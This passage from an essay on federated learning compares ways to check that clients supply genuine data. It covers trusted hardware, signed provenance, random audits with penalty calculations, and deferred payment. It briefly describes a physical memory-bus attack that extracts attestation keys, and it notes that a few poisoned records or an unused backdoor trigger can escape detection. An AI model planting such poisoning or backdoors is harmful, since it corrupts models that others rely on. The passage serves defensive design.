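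Physical attacks matter here because the client owns the machine. SecurityWeek reports that researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech put a device between a server's processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's trusted environments. An attacker who has the keys that sign reports can make an unprotected program look protected. According to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), the company plans no fix because its design never covered physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but much less so for a client with a reason to cheat. The attack targeted server chips, not the kind of processor in Sentinel's tests.

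Trusted hardware can instead go on the server to protect clients from the operator, as in Google's newer system for phones and in *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federation for farm data. It could also restore individual scores, because a program inside the protected area could test each update and release only its score. The clients would have to trust the hardware and whoever guards it, and the quality of the scores would be limited by the quality of the test set.

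### Signatures at the source

*Sentry* (2025) uses signed provenance, in which each data provider signs a fingerprint of its dataset so that a trainer can check who supplied the data and that nobody has changed it since. The signature doesn't show that the data is real, because a hospital could also sign invented scans.

It is better if the recording device signs the data. Nikon added this feature to its Z6III camera, and describes it as a way to prove that a photo comes from a Nikon camera and to detect later changes. A medical scanner could similarly sign each scan, and a simulator without the scanner's key couldn't produce the signature. But a camera will also sign a photo of a screen showing a fake image.

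The signatures also depend on the device. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports that a photographer got a Z6III to sign images fraudulently, after which Nikon withdrew every certificate it had issued. But according to heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, cameras that hadn't gone online since then continued to sign, and the standard checking tools accepted their photos because they don't check whether a certificate has been withdrawn.

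A scanner can't sign the diagnosis, because that is a person's judgement. A doctor's signature shows who made the diagnosis, which helps to hold someone responsible, but it doesn't show whether the diagnosis is right.

### Random audits

An audit compares some of the client's records with the world, for example by checking a scan against the patient's file or having a second specialist label it. Suppose a client gains 10 by cheating, the server has 5% of clients audited, and an audit always finds the cheating. The penalty must exceed 10 / 0.05 = 200. In general,

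penalty > gain from cheating / (share of clients audited × chance that an audit finds the cheating).

An auditor doesn't need to read every record. Suppose the auditor checks 30 of a client's records at random, and the client's gain is proportional to the share of records it fakes.

| Share of records faked | Gain | Chance that the auditor finds a fake | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 26% | 77 |
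| 10% | 10 | 96% | 209 |
| 100% | 100 | 100% | 2,000 |

A client that cheats for money therefore gains little by faking only a few records, because its gain shrinks faster than its risk as it fakes fewer. But a saboteur may need to poison only a few records.

The auditor must sample records from the dataset the client actually trained on, because otherwise the client could prepare a clean sample. Commitments solve this by letting the client open the chosen records and show that they belong to the dataset it fixed before training. *Training Witnesses* (2026) applies random sampling to the training itself to check which data a run used and did not use, with much less overhead than a full proof. Both methods help an audit but don't replace it, because someone still has to check the records against reality.

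An audit requires someone who is allowed to see the data. Federated learning is designed to keep the data from the server's operator, and rival clients are even less suitable as auditors. A hospital's own regulator or accreditation body may already have legal access to patient files, though not necessarily for this purpose. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2025) describes a data trustee, an independent body that oversees the legal and ethical use of data. Such a body could audit the data and report only a pass or fail to the server. The federation should choose and pay the auditor, because an auditor chosen and paid by the client has a reason to be lenient.

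Verification results can be added to a long-term record of each client, but Wu and Konstantinidis find that most reputation systems track how participants behave and overlook the quality of the data they share. Contracts can also help. The refund scheme of Procaccia and colleagues suits institutions that agree to supply a set number of records, and an audit clause could let the federation check that they did. In *Attestream* (2026), a system for distributing data to firms that train on it, a ledger confirms only that a firm has registered a model, and the provider uses spot checks to test whether the model is genuine.

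There is usually no separate record to audit a phone's data against. If a phone reports that its owner typed a sentence, no other file shows whether a person or a program typed it.

### Paying after the results are known

The server can also hold back part of the payment until people have used the model. Three hospitals could wait a year, compare the predicted lengths of stay with the actual ones, and pay the rest only if the predictions were good. A client whose simulated data passed the test-set check would then receive full payment only if the model also predicted well for patients admitted after the client made up the data.

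All clients share the same result, so a bonus based on it only weakly rewards each client's own care. Suppose 20 hospitals each get a bonus if the model does well, careful labelling costs each hospital 3, and one careless hospital lowers the chance of success by one percentage point. Each bonus must exceed 300 to make careful labelling worthwhile, so the federation could owe 6,000 for work that costs 60 in total. The server could use smaller bonuses if it kept each client's updates and rescored them on the new outcomes, but secure aggregation prevents that.

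Deferred payment works better for a client whose data nobody else has. If only one clinic supplied scans of a rare disease, the model's later errors on that disease can mostly be traced to that clinic's data. A year with 20,000 patients would also include about 200 cases of a disease that had five in a test set of 500. The delay therefore helps most where test sets and comparisons between clients are weakest.

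If payment waits for outcomes, someone has to report them, often the same hospitals that are being paid. Clients have to trust that the federation will still exist and pay in a year, and a small clinic may need the money sooner. Phones that take part only once can't easily wait. A backdoor can also go undetected if nobody uses its trigger before the payment.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it assumes | What it reveals | What it misses |
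|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from secure sums | Honest reports and a test set that clients share | The test set to clients, and each client's reported results to the server | False reports, and fabricated data that does well on the test |
| Proofs of training | The client commits to its data in advance and can afford the proofs | That the training was correct, and any property the client proves | Fabricated records and wrong labels |
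| Trusted hardware on clients | An honest manufacturer, and a client that can't break into its own machine | Which program ran, and a record of its steps | Fabricated records, wrong labels and physical attacks |
| Signed provenance | Keys that stay secret | Which device or institution produced a record | Staged recordings and wrong labels |
| Random audits | An independent auditor, a way to look up the truth, and penalties clients can pay | Some records, to the auditor | A few poisoned records, and saboteurs who gain more than the penalty |
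| Deferred payment | Honest reports of outcomes, and clients who can wait | How the model performs in use | One careless client among many, and backdoors |

For institutions, the remedies work best together. A hospital could commit to its scans, train on trusted hardware, and show an auditor 30 scans chosen at random. The commitment prevents the hospital from preparing a clean sample for the audit, the hardware ties the update to the committed scans, and the auditor compares the scans and their labels with the patients' files.

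Most phones can't use this combination, but their owners have little reason to cheat unless the server pays cash. A fee for each update could make it profitable to run thousands of simulated phones.
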